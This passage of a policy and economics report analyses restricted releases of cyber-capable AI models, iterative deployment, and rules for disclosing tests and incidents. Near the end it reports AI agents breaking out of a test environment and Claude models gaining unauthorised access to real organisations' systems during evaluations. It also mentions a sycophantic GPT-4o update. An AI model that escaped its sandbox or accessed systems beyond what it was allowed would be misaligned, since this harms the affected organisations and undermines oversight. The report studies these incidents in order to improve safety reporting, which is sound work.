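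Some benefits reached firms without access to Mythos Preview. Software companies pay independent researchers to report flaws. These researchers could not use the model and faced new competition from the companies' own teams. Those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Firms in China and Russia could not get the model, so their customers had to rely on weaker tools.

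The size of the partners' lead is uncertain. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. On a set of 898 real vulnerabilities that Mosk also cites, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. By that measure, attackers who could get around GPT-5.5's restrictions on hacking already had access to a model about three quarters as capable.

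After Mythos Preview, Anthropic released later Mythos models only to selected users, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A small group of vetted partners received Mythos 5 but lost access because of US export controls. Some US organisations regained access once the government approved. Mythos 5.1 again went to a few vetted organisations. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 for vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, and Fable 5.2 for general use. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers on dangerous subjects.

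Google chose a much shorter restriction for Gemini 4 Carbon. It already had a limited access programme for governments and trusted partners called Fairwind, announced in September by Flynn (2026) in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Fairwind has over 650 partners, among them national cyber agencies and operators of hospitals, power grids and telephone networks. Applicants go through a background check. Partners must log all use and can't pass access on, and only their internal security teams may use the tools.

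Google released Carbon to a selected group of cyber defenders on 28 October, with no date for a wider release. Thirteen days later, it opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription costing at least $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). The results Google published in October came from its own tests. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) lists scores of 88.2% for finding real vulnerabilities and 71.0% for patching them.

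| Model | First users | Wider access | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations | About 150 more organisations after eight weeks | Over 10,000 serious flaws found by early June |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Selected cyber defenders | Paying customers after 13 days | Google's own test scores |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Vetted defenders and life scientists | Fable 5.2, with safeguards, for general use | Anthropic's own test scores, including 89.6% for rediscovering known flaws |

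In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender needs at least four weekly rounds to ship a patch, so thirteen days would not be enough to ship even one before attackers got the model. Real defenders can work faster, but their users still have to install the patch.

A longer window might not have achieved much more, though. Constantin reports that Carbon scored 59 on a general index of AI ability, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Google would have kept customers waiting while attackers turned to models almost as good. Anthropic had a larger lead in April, so it had more to offer defenders. Competition can shorten a protective window even if every developer would like a longer one, because each developer's restriction protects defenders only while its rivals also lack or restrict a comparable model.

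Anthropic's split between Mythos and Fable needs no end date, because defenders keep their advantage for as long as Fable's safeguards work and no rival offers the same abilities without them. The split also changes what Anthropic can learn. Vetted defenders can show how useful the model is for repairs, but hardly anything about what criminals would do with it. Fable's public users include people who try to get around the safeguards, so Anthropic can find weaknesses that a trial among defenders would miss.

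### Iterative deployment and its limits

Developers often defend early public access as iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable models one at a time so that developers and the public can learn from each before the next. OpenAI gave a similar reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update contains one of the better arguments for the policy, even though it describes a failure. OpenAI writes that it can't predict every issue, that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. It also found that many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. No test before release could have measured this, since people developed the habit by using the product. The earlier model by Gans supports the same point, because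 in that model a planner who can learn only from use gains no information by waiting.

OpenAI benefits commercially from early release, so its support for the policy is weak evidence that the policy is right. The argument for the policy is strong when harms are frequent, quick to appear and reversible. In the GPT-4o case, the company found the problem within days and removed the update within a week.

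The main objection is that some harms are too severe for society to learn about this way. Stages reduce the number of harms, but only after at least one has happened. Suppose a dangerous model causes a catastrophe once per million uses on average. With a single stage of a million uses, the probability of a catastrophe is 63%. With all four stages it is 67%, because the early stages add 111,000 uses and only a catastrophe would make the developer stop.

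Stages help against catastrophes only if smaller events give warning. Suppose near misses, such as attacks that the developer's monitoring blocks just in time, are ten times as common as catastrophes, and the developer withdraws the model after any stage that includes a near miss. The probability of a catastrophe then falls from 67% to 28%, or to 4% if near misses are a hundred times as common. Whether iterative deployment is reasonable for the most dangerous abilities therefore depends largely on whether catastrophes have frequent, recognisable precursors and whether a developer would withdraw a popular model after a near miss.

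Malicious users can also keep early stages from producing warnings. A criminal who finds a way around a safeguard during an early stage may keep it secret until the model has more users or more powerful tools. Landolt and colleagues cite earlier work on the best moment to use a stockpiled exploit, and the same reasoning applies here. A stage with few incidents may therefore mean that attackers are waiting, so it is not evidence of safety.

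Slow social effects are hard to detect for a different reason. If chatbots gradually made people worse at judging their own ideas, no single conversation would count as an incident. Once most people used similar products, a developer might also have nobody to compare its users with. The developer could keep some volunteers on an older version for comparison, but would have to start before the new version spread.

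Whether society as a whole learns from iterative deployment also depends on who sees the results. Mosk could measure the effects of Project Glasswing because software companies publish the flaws in their products in a common international system, with dates, severity scores and usually the name of whoever found them. When an AI model fails during a restricted stage, there is no such record unless the developer or one of its chosen users decides to report the failure.

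## How a duty to disclose changes the incentive to test

A duty to report failures and test results would create a public record for AI models like the one that already exists for software flaws. But a developer that must publish whatever it finds may test less thoroughly. How serious this problem is depends mainly on what the developer can do with a bad result and whether outsiders can tell that it ran a test.

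### Why silence looks bad

Without a duty to disclose, a lab with good results will usually publish them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, is a standard source for the argument that the other labs must then follow. Suppose every lab has tested its model and knows its q. The labs with the lowest q publish. Customers infer that the silent labs are worse than average, so the best of the silent labs gains by publishing too. This continues until only the worst lab, which has no reason to publish, is silent. Economists call this unravelling, and if it always happened, a legal duty to disclose would be unnecessary.

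Voluntary disclosure often fails in practice. It works only if customers notice that a result is missing and draw the right conclusion, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) points out that restaurants usually did not show customers their hygiene reports until the law required it. A whole industry may also prefer silence. No cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI lab with a comparatively safe model could be in the same position.

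Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, argue that even attentive customers may be unable to tell whether a silent firm found something bad or never tested. When they can't, firms with bad results can hide among firms that never tested.

Suppose that labs' models are spread evenly between q = 0 and q = 0.4, that a share t of the labs, chosen at random, have tested, and that a test reveals q exactly. Let x be the customers' estimate of q for a silent lab. Tested labs with a q below x publish, and the others keep quiet. For x to be correct, it must equal the true average of the untested labs and the tested labs above x, which gives

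x = 0.4·[1 − √(1 − t)]/t.

| Share of labs that have tested | Customers' estimate of q for a silent lab | Share of tested labs that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5% | 49% |
| 50% | 23.4% | 41% |
| 90% | 30.4% | 24% |
| 99% | 36.4% | 9% |
| 100% | 40% | only the very worst |

Even when nine labs in ten have tested, about a quarter of those that tested can still hide their results. This hurts the untested labs, because customers treat them as if their average q were 30% when it is 20%. An untested lab would like to prove that it has no results to hide, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this. A government can come closer, because it can demand documents and make people testify under oath.

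### How a duty can reduce testing

A duty to disclose stops labs from hiding bad results, but it also makes testing less attractive. If the law forces every lab to publish what it knows, customers conclude that a silent lab knows nothing, and they treat it as average instead of suspecting that it is hiding something. Labs therefore lose less by not testing, and a bad result becomes more damaging because they must publish it. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish every finding. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, were among the first to study this problem. According to Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, the 1984 paper assumed that tests cost nothing, so expense cannot be the only reason to avoid testing.

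However, less testing isn't always a loss. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that sellers who may keep silent investigate too much, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. A seller gains from good news partly because it can charge more than untested rivals, which gives it a reason to pay for a test even if the test does little to help anyone make a better decision.

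An invented example shows how both worries can be right. A million potential customers value a product at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. The product costs nothing to supply. It is equally likely to be safe or to do an average of $50 of harm to each user, and users bear that harm. By setting the most profitable price in each case, the lab earns $25 million if customers know the product is safe, $6.25 million if they know it is dangerous, and $14.06 million if they know only the odds.

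Under a duty to disclose, a lab that tests earns $25 million or $6.25 million with equal probability. The average is $15.63 million, which is $1.56 million more than the lab would earn without testing. If disclosure is voluntary and customers don't expect labs to test, the lab can publish good news and withhold bad news, which makes the test worth $5.47 million to it. Once customers realise that labs are testing, they think worse of a lab that publishes nothing, so the test is worth even more. For the lab and its customers together, the information is worth $2.34 million, because more people buy the product when it is safe and fewer when it is not.

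| Cost of the test | With a duty to disclose | With voluntary disclosure | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.56 million | Labs test | Labs test | No difference |
| $1.56 to $2.34 million | Labs don't test | Labs test | Voluntary |
| $2.34 to $5.47 million | Labs don't test | Labs test | Duty |

In the last row, labs spend more on tests than the information is worth, which is Shavell's concern. The middle row arises because customers keep part of the benefit of better information, so a lab with a duty to disclose undervalues the test. This doesn't happen in Shavell's model, where the seller has all the bargaining power and so collects the full value of what it learns.

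The example favors voluntary disclosure because every lab faces the same testing cost, so others can infer the danger from a lab's silence. If costs differ, some labs won't test, and a lab that hides bad results looks the same as one that never tested. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can then be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

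### When a lab can repair the fault

So far, customers have used the test only to learn what they were buying. An AI lab can often also use a bad result to fix its model before release, so it is more serious when a lab skips a test.

Let the probability that a model is unsafe be q = 0.3. The model brings in a profit of 1, and if it is unsafe the lab also pays a liability of L = 1. A test costs 0.05 and always gives the right answer. If the lab releases without testing, it expects to earn

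1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.70.

If it can test and repair a fault privately, and a repaired model is worth 0.5 after the cost of the repair, it expects

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.80.

But if it has to disclose the fault, and disclosure ends the product, it expects only

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.65.

The duty to disclose therefore leads the lab to skip the test. Nobody learns whether the model is safe, and the share of released models that are unsafe rises from zero to 30%. Suppose an unsafe model does harm of D = 3, of which the lab pays 1, and customers gain nothing beyond what they pay. Society then gets 0.80 from private testing and repair, compared with 0.10 from untested release.

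The duty to disclose discourages testing only when the liability, L, is between 0.67 and 1.17. Below 0.67, the lab won't test under either rule, because faults cost it too little. Above 1.17, it tests under both, because releasing an unsafe model would be too expensive. The duty also does no damage when the lab learns of a fault without looking for it, for instance from a customer's complaint. At L = 0.4, a lab that knew of a fault would earn 0.6 by releasing the model unrepaired and 0.5 by repairing it, so a duty to disclose would protect people.

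The lab's incentive to test depends just as much on what happens after disclosure. At L = 1, the lab still tests if a repaired model is worth more than 0.17 to it once the fault is public. Customers who forgive a repaired fault, or a regulator who allows the product back on the market, can therefore keep the lab testing without letting it hide faults.

The example assumes that disclosure would end the product, which requires that somebody not be fully compensated for harm. These could be customers who doubt that the lab could pay, or people outside the market for whom a regulator acts. If a firm fully compensates its customers for every harm, whatever care it took, they have no reason to mind the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell show that the two disclosure rules are then equivalent. If the lab is liable only for negligence and is careful enough to avoid it, customers bear the remaining harm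 and the conflict returns.

Full liability can even give a lab a reason to publish bad news. Suppose customers can reduce a risk themselves, for example by not giving an AI agent access to their payment systems, and lose their right to compensation if they don't take such precautions. The lab then wants them to know about the risk, because their precautions reduce what it has to pay.

A government could require both the test and the disclosure. In the example, a lab that could release only after testing would expect to earn 0.65, which is still better than giving up. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be compulsory if the state can also control testing, but they doubt the state knows enough to control it well. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists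 a flame for 30 minutes, but not how poisonous its smoke is. A regulator that chose the tests for AI models would also have to foresee which dangers mattered.

### Labs that already suspect something

Shavell assumed that before any test, the seller knows no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat drop this assumption. In their example, a homeowner suspects after ten years of living in the house that underground water may be damaging the foundations. The owner can hire a surveyor, but would then have to show the report to a buyer.

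When information is useful mainly for repairing damage, a duty to disclose it can discourage investigation by the people most likely to find damage. For example, owners of good houses hire surveyors to show buyers that their houses are sound, while owners who suspect water damage skip the survey so that buyers will assume their houses are average. Similarly, an AI lab whose staff have noticed odd behaviour may have the strongest reason not to commission a proper test.

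More sellers investigate when they are allowed to withhold bad news. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, the extra investigation doesn't help, because buyers can't repair damage they don't know about. It becomes useful when the seller can make repairs before the sale, which is closer to an AI lab's position.

Bar-Gill and Porat also propose a compromise in which the seller has to reveal what it knows, but only after the contract is final. This gives the seller more incentive to investigate than immediate disclosure does, but less than a right to silence. A comparable rule for labs would give them time to repair a fault before they had to publish it. The lab in the earlier example would still run the test as long as the repaired model was worth more than 0.17 after late publication. However, most customers of an AI company can cancel the month after a disclosure, unlike a house buyer, who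 has already paid.

Under a voluntary disclosure rule, a business customer could still ask the lab whether it had run a test and got a bad result. If the law required a truthful answer, the customer could learn everything the lab was entitled to keep private. Bar-Gill and Porat conclude that a voluntary rule works only if the seller may lie in reply. Few regulators would want to let a company lie about a dangerous model.

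### Penalties and easy tests

Raising the penalty for concealment can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who owes damages to buyers if it is caught withholding an estimate of the value of what it sold. The seller discloses less often when the damages are higher or when it is more likely to be caught, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price buyers will pay in this way.

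*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that the risk of being sued for withholding bad news also leads firms to publish good news less often. If firms have to disclose bad news, investors can take silence as a good sign, so firms have less need to announce good news. Marinovic and Varas still think a stricter legal environment may improve the flow of information, particularly when publishing would reveal something useful to competitors.

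A lab may also consider what it can advertise when choosing what to test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who picks one of several tests, any of which may fail to produce a usable result. A seller with a bad result can therefore claim to have none. If buyers could see which test the seller had taken, its average price would be the same whichever it chose, so it would not pay for a test. Because buyers can't see which test it took, the seller tests even when it has to pay, and hides bad results.

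Sellers in this model tend to choose simple pass-or-fail tests that are too easy. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a test yields no usable result 10% of the time. Under DeMarzo and colleagues' rule, the seller sets the pass mark at the value buyers assign to a silent seller, here 0.24, so 76% of products would pass. Prices would follow quality most closely with a pass mark of about 0.55, which only 45% would reach. A minimum standard for the test would therefore give buyers more information. When the cost of testing varies between sellers, the standard would also reduce the number that pay for a certificate.

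Labs that must publish test results can respond by running tests they expect to pass. Dranove and Jin describe a related problem, in which sellers improve the aspects of quality they must report and neglect the rest. For example, if a rule covered cyberattacks but not manipulation of users, labs could move safety staff from work on manipulation to work on cyberattacks.

### Safety research that slows the product

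So far we have counted only the money a test costs, but an AI lab may give up more by diverting engineers and computing power from its next model. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), build their model around this choice between testing and development. They mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, never delivered them, and later disbanded the team.

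In the model, a firm devotes a share e of its resources to investigating possible harm and the rest to developing its product. The investigation succeeds with probability e, in which case everyone learns the harm. If the investigation fails but the product succeeds, a regulator can investigate after release. The regulator needs proof of harm to fine the firm, but may be able to ban the product without it.

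To see what the firm will do, suppose that the product succeeds with probability 1 − e. Let P₁ be the firm's average profit from a successful product if the harm is known and P₀ its average profit if it is not. The firm chooses e to maximise

(1 − e)·[e·P₁ + (1 − e)·P₀],

which gives

e = (P₁ − 2P₀)/[2(P₁ − P₀)]

if P₁ is more than twice P₀, and zero otherwise. In this version, the firm investigates only if knowledge would more than double its profit.

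Good regulation after release can remove this incentive. If a product's expected harm is small compared with its value, the efficient decision is to leave it on the market while its harm is unknown. Suppose the full profit is 1, fines and bans reduce it to an average of 0.6 once the harm is known, and the regulator discovers the harm on its own 30% of the time. Then P₁ is 0.6 and P₀ is 0.88, so testing would reduce the firm's average profit by 0.28, in addition to the cost of the test.

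If the expected harm is large, the efficient decision is to ban the product unless someone shows that its harm is acceptable. In this model, the regulator cares about consumers and ignores profits, so it investigates hard enough only if it can collect the largest possible fine from any product it allows. That fine takes the firm's whole profit, so P₁ is zero and the firm again has no reason to investigate, even though showing that the harm is acceptable would lift the ban.

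Figueroa and colleagues prove, for their model in general, that rules that make the regulator act efficiently lead the firm to do no investigation of its own. When expected harm is large, a government can restore the firm's incentive to investigate by lowering the fines and limiting the regulator's budget. If that raised P₁ to 0.5 and lowered P₀ to 0.15, the firm would devote 29% of its resources to investigation. These changes would also make the regulator less capable and lead to some unjustified bans.

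In the paper's numerical examples, the product is worth 2 before subtracting harm, and half of that value goes to consumers. When the expected harm is 1.49, an all-powerful planner would have the firm spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but the best workable rules leave this at zero because the distortions would outweigh the benefits. When the expected harm is 1.65, the planner would choose 43%, and under the best workable rules the firm spends 38%.

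These results apply best to harms that a firm can't repair. Figueroa and colleagues have in mind products such as asbestos and leaded paint, which are hard to modify once somebody discovers the harm, although they also include social media platforms. But a lab that can retrain its model gains from finding a fault even when the regulator is excellent. Figueroa and colleagues also assume that every finding automatically becomes public. They leave concealment to later work, and expect it to make regulators more cautious, which could weaken or strengthen firms' incentive to investigate.

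Whether regulators or firms should investigate risks depends on which can do it with fewer resources. Figueroa and colleagues assign the task mainly to regulators for aerospace, where methods for assessing harm are well established, and mainly to firms for digital platforms, which outsiders find hard to assess. AI models are also hard for outsiders to assess, but a lab in a close race gives up a lot when it moves staff from development to investigation.

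### Competition and the total amount of testing

The two-firm model of early release held the quality of tests fixed. Figueroa and colleagues let it vary in a model where two firms compete for a market that only one can win. Each firm devotes less to investigation than a monopolist would, because every engineer it moves to safety work reduces its chance of winning. But two firms are now investigating, and everyone learns what either one finds. The total effect depends on how much luck influences who wins, which the table measures by the spread of the random part of the result.

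| Role of luck in who wins | Share of resources each firm spends on investigation | Chance that at least one firm finds the harm | The same chance with a monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 1.00 | 18.1% | 32.9% | 47.5% |
| 1.75 | 29.2% | 49.9% | 47.5% |
| 2.00 | 30.8% | 52.1% | 47.5% |

When a small lead in development nearly always decides the winner, competing firms don't investigate harm, so the regulator has to. When luck matters more, the public is more likely to learn of the harm with two competing firms than with one. This result depends on both products causing the same harm and on neither firm being able to hide what it finds.

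### Telling rivals what a test found

In the earlier example of four labs looking for a hazard, keeping findings private raised each lab's effort but made the findings much less useful. When labs are searching for a safeguard that works, secrecy also helps by keeping one lab's failures from discouraging the others.

Suppose five labs think there is an even chance that a new safeguard is good, and that a good one succeeds in 30% of trials. Each lab runs one trial, and all five fail. If the results are public, every lab lowers its estimate of the chance that the safeguard is good to 14%, and they probably all give up. If the results are private, each lab knows only of its own failure and still puts the chance at 41%, which may be high enough to try again.

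Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in a different paper also called *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, show that when results are public, even a mediator can't get the players to experiment beyond the lone player's cutoff. When results are private, the players can achieve the best outcome for the group, provided that they start out optimistic enough and successes are not too likely in any one trial. They can do this without exchanging data, by sending each other yes-or-no messages that nobody can check. But these players lose nothing when others learn of a success. A lab that competes for customers could, so it might keep a good safeguard to itself.

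Communication between labs also takes effort. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) studies this using the success-based model of Keller and colleagues, with two players who must give up some payoff to observe each other.

If players have to pay to give information away, they never do, because only a success would prompt a useful response from the other player, and after a success there is nothing left to learn. The encouragement effect is missing for the same reason. If players can instead pay for each other's results, they do so when they are moderately hopeful. In some equilibria they then take turns, with one experimenting while the other watches and pays for the results. Publishing a safety finding takes staff time, so the first result is a reason to expect too little voluntary publication from AI labs, even those with nothing to hide.

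Yet free communication is not the best policy in this model either. Marlats and Ménager find that learning is fastest at an intermediate price. Total experimentation rises with the price of communication, because players who can't easily watch each other have less reason to wait, but at a very high price they learn only from their own experiments. Hodgson's simulations of confidentiality periods in the North Sea showed a similar trade-off.

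### News about danger and news about ability

In a race to release first, secrecy can also make a lab more careful, because it has to wonder why its rival has not released yet. Suppose two labs have models so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and the probability q that they are unsafe is 0.2. Each lab has a private test that detects an unsafe model half the time and never fails a safe one. Lab A's model passes, which lowers A's q to 0.11. A believes that lab B would release immediately after a pass, and that there is an 80% chance B has finished testing. B has released nothing, so A should raise its q to 0.27, because B may have found a danger that A missed.

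Given the break-even point of 0.167 from the first dollar example, lab A now has reason to delay its release and test again. If both labs had to publish their results immediately, B's silence would mean only that it had not finished testing. Lab A's q would stay at 0.11, and it could release right away to get ahead of B. But if B's test had failed, A would know for certain from the published result that its own model was unsafe. Disclosure therefore prevents the worst releases but speeds up the others, including some that a second test would have stopped.

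This applies to news about danger. A report that reveals how capable a rival's model is can have quite different effects. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study a race in which two competitors each divide their effort between performance and safety, and a disaster would harm both.

The starting point is an older model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the competitor with the better performance always wins. In a hypothetical example, lab A has an ability of 0.9 and lab B has 0.6, and effort devoted to safety reduces performance by the same amount. If A knows B's ability, it can devote almost 0.3 to safety and still be sure to win. If B's ability is 0.88 instead, A can devote less than 0.02. Publishing the labs' abilities therefore makes an uneven race safer and a close one more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found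 that the added danger in close races can outweigh the added safety in uneven ones, leaving everyone worse off when abilities are public.

Emery and colleagues show that this depends on tiny leads being decisive. If luck also affects who wins, skimping on safety improves a lab's chances less, and public knowledge is often safer than secrecy. Labs that know they are far apart then take fewer risks, whereas labs that can't see each other's progress keep taking them in case the race is close. They give the Manhattan Project as an example of the danger of secrecy. The American government continued partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb, although some physicists feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere.

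They also find that the race is riskier in every case they consider if the loser's technology, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. The competitor that is behind tends to take fewer safety precautions, and each competitor has a reason to rely on the other's safety work.

The leading labs already publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and in autumn 2026 those scores were close together. Rivals would therefore learn little from a duty to report the abilities of released models. They could learn much more from a duty to report on models that a lab uses only internally, and whether that made labs race less would depend on how large the hidden gaps between labs turned out to be.

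A regulator could try to separate the two kinds of news by having labs publish faults and failed safeguards but report ability scores only to the regulator. This works for a fault such as sycophancy, which reveals little about how advanced a model is, but it works badly for cyberattacks, because a finding that a model can build working exploits reveals both a danger and how capable the model is.

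## Which disclosure rules address which failure

A disclosure rule has to specify what developers report, to whom and when. Outcome disclosure covers incidents and harms that occurred in use. Exposure disclosure covers how widely people have used a model and for what. Test disclosure covers test results, including unfavourable ones. Developers can report any of these to the public, to a regulator, or to a confidential pool, where developers can see each other's reports but the public can't.

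The best disclosure rule depends on which failure is most serious. Labs may free-ride on rivals' tests, repeat mistakes a rival has already made, conceal bad results, or release too early. The table compares five designs.

| Rule | What developers report | To whom and when | What it reduces | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required test with disclosure | Tests | Regulator or public, before release | Early release, concealed results, free-riding on the required tests | Labs prepare for the test and neglect other dangers |
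| Incident reports with usage figures | Outcomes and exposure | Regulator and public, within days | Repeated mistakes, and free-riding while firms watch for accidents | Labs look less hard for incidents |
| Protection for prompt reporters | Outcomes, especially near misses | Independent body, within days | Concealed results, repeated mistakes | Labs have less reason to prevent incidents |
| Temporary confidentiality | Tests or outcomes | Pool and regulator at once, public later | Concealed results, and free-riding by labs outside the pool | Repeated mistakes outside the pool |
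| Prize or shared cost for testing | Tests | Those who pay, when the test ends | Free-riding | Duplicated work |

Publishing test results immediately makes concealment harder, but it also lets rivals use the results without paying for the tests. Immediate publication therefore works best where every lab has to test or where rivals share the cost.

### Required tests

If labs must publish their test results but may choose whether to test, some will stop testing. Requiring the test as well prevents them from opting out or relying on a rival to test instead. It also delays an early release by at least as long as the test takes.

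A lab could still run ten versions of a test and publish only the most flattering result. Drug companies could once do the same with trials, but American law now requires them to enter most trials in a public register near the start, so outsiders can see when a result is missing. If labs registered safety tests this way, outsiders could distinguish a lab with a bad result from one that had never tested. Someone outside the lab would still have to check that the registered tests were hard enough.

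Test results also don't show whether the company acted on them. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and the company released it anyway. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs record who supplied the evidence for each important decision, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that names the person who decided but not those who objected, so that junior staff could object safely. A lab could start alone, because the record reveals nothing about its models' abilities. The proposal addresses early release, but it wouldn't help a rival find the same fault in its own model.

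Disclosure rules that apply only at release don't cover models that a lab cancels. If a lab cancels a model because of a bad test result, rivals may build the same fault into their own models without knowing about the result. Rules on disclosing test results should therefore cover cancelled models, at least in reports to a regulator or shared pool.

### Incident reports and usage figures

Incident reports can stop rivals from repeating a mistake. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes how users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident can report it, as well as developers. Reports from people other than the developer make incidents harder to conceal.

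The number of incidents means little without the number of uses. After OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one in 35,000 transcripts, though allowing for chance, the underlying rate is probably between one in 14,000 and one in 130,000. Outsiders could not have estimated this range if Anthropic had published only the number of cases. The rate is still hard to apply to other evaluations or to customers' use, where models may have more or fewer opportunities to reach the internet.

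Usage figures don't correct for how hard a lab looks for incidents. Suppose two labs' models are used equally often and have ten incidents each, but one lab notices eight and the other notices two. The careless lab appears four times as safe. An incident report should therefore also describe how the developer monitors its models and what kinds of incidents it would miss.

How much good a report does for rivals depends on how soon they hear of it. Suppose three rivals have a model with the same fault, which does one harm a day at each of them, and each rival would take 90 days on average to discover the fault on its own. If they hear of it after T days and fix it immediately, the expected number of harms at all three is

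3 × 90 × (1 − e^(−T/90)).

| Rivals hear of the fault after | Expected harms at the three rivals |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 9 |
| 15 days | 41 |
| 60 days | 131 |
| 1 year | 265 |
| Never | 270 |

A yearly report prevents almost nothing in this example, because the rivals have usually found the fault themselves by the time the report comes out. It can still inform lawmakers and researchers who study trends.

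### Protection for prompt reporters

Suppose an incident would cost a lab a $10 million fine and $5 million in lost sales if it became public, and there is a one-in-five chance that outsiders would discover it on their own. Staying silent then costs the lab $3 million on average, while reporting costs $15 million. If the regulator waives the fine for labs that report promptly, reporting still costs $5 million. The lab prefers to report only if the regulator both waives the fine and keeps the report confidential.

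A regulator could instead add a penalty for concealment. In the example, it would have to exceed $60 million without the waiver, or $10 million with it. The maximum penalty under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is $1 million per violation, which would add only $200,000 to the expected cost of concealment.

Aviation has combined a waiver with confidentiality for half a century. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

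The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had little reason to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports of dangerous situations. NASA removes the names and returns a slip that proves the date of the report. It publishes anonymised reports in a searchable database and sends alerts about urgent hazards.

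If somebody reports a violation within ten days and the FAA later learns of it from another source, the FAA can record the violation but imposes no fine or suspension. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA had not found another violation by the same person in the previous five years. It covers only the FAA's own penalties, so victims can still sue.

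These conditions answer the main objection to such protection, which is that it gives labs less reason to prevent incidents. In the example above, a lab that concealed its incidents expected each one to cost it $3 million, but with full protection it expects to lose nothing. Aviation avoids most of this problem by protecting only reports of honest mistakes that did no serious damage. A separate rule requires airlines to notify federal investigators of accidents immediately. A similar reporting system for AI would require labs to report serious harm publicly and give them a protected channel for reporting near misses. Near misses are especially useful if catastrophes are too rare or too severe to learn from directly.

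Two features of aviation would be harder to copy. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few leading AI labs, and a detailed account of an agent's escape might identify the lab to anyone who follows the field. Aviation also has good figures for flights and hours, which airlines report separately, so investigators can calculate accident rates even though voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

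The body that received AI reports would need technical skill and no power to punish. The UK's AI Security Institute is a plausible model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, was published with a statement by the experts who led its drafting. They praise the institute for recruiting leading specialists even though it has no regulation to enforce.

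### Confidentiality for a limited time

A confidentiality period lets other developers fix a flaw before the public, including criminals, can read about it. Software researchers already work this way. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

A longer delay before disclosure rewards the lab that did the work, as in the simulations of North Sea oil, but findings about AI models go out of date too quickly for a delay of several years. The pool also needs a fixed publication date and a regulator among its members. Otherwise the labs might all keep quiet about a danger their products share, as cigarette makers did.

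While customers wait, they can't take precautions against a fault they don't know about. The developer should therefore tell them immediately what to switch off and keep only the method of attack confidential.

Pool members could also free-ride by reading others' findings and contributing none. The pool could limit access to contributors, but a lab shut out might then repeat a dangerous mistake. A workable compromise would be to send every developer warnings about specific dangers and reserve detailed test methods and tools for contributors.

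### Prizes and shared costs

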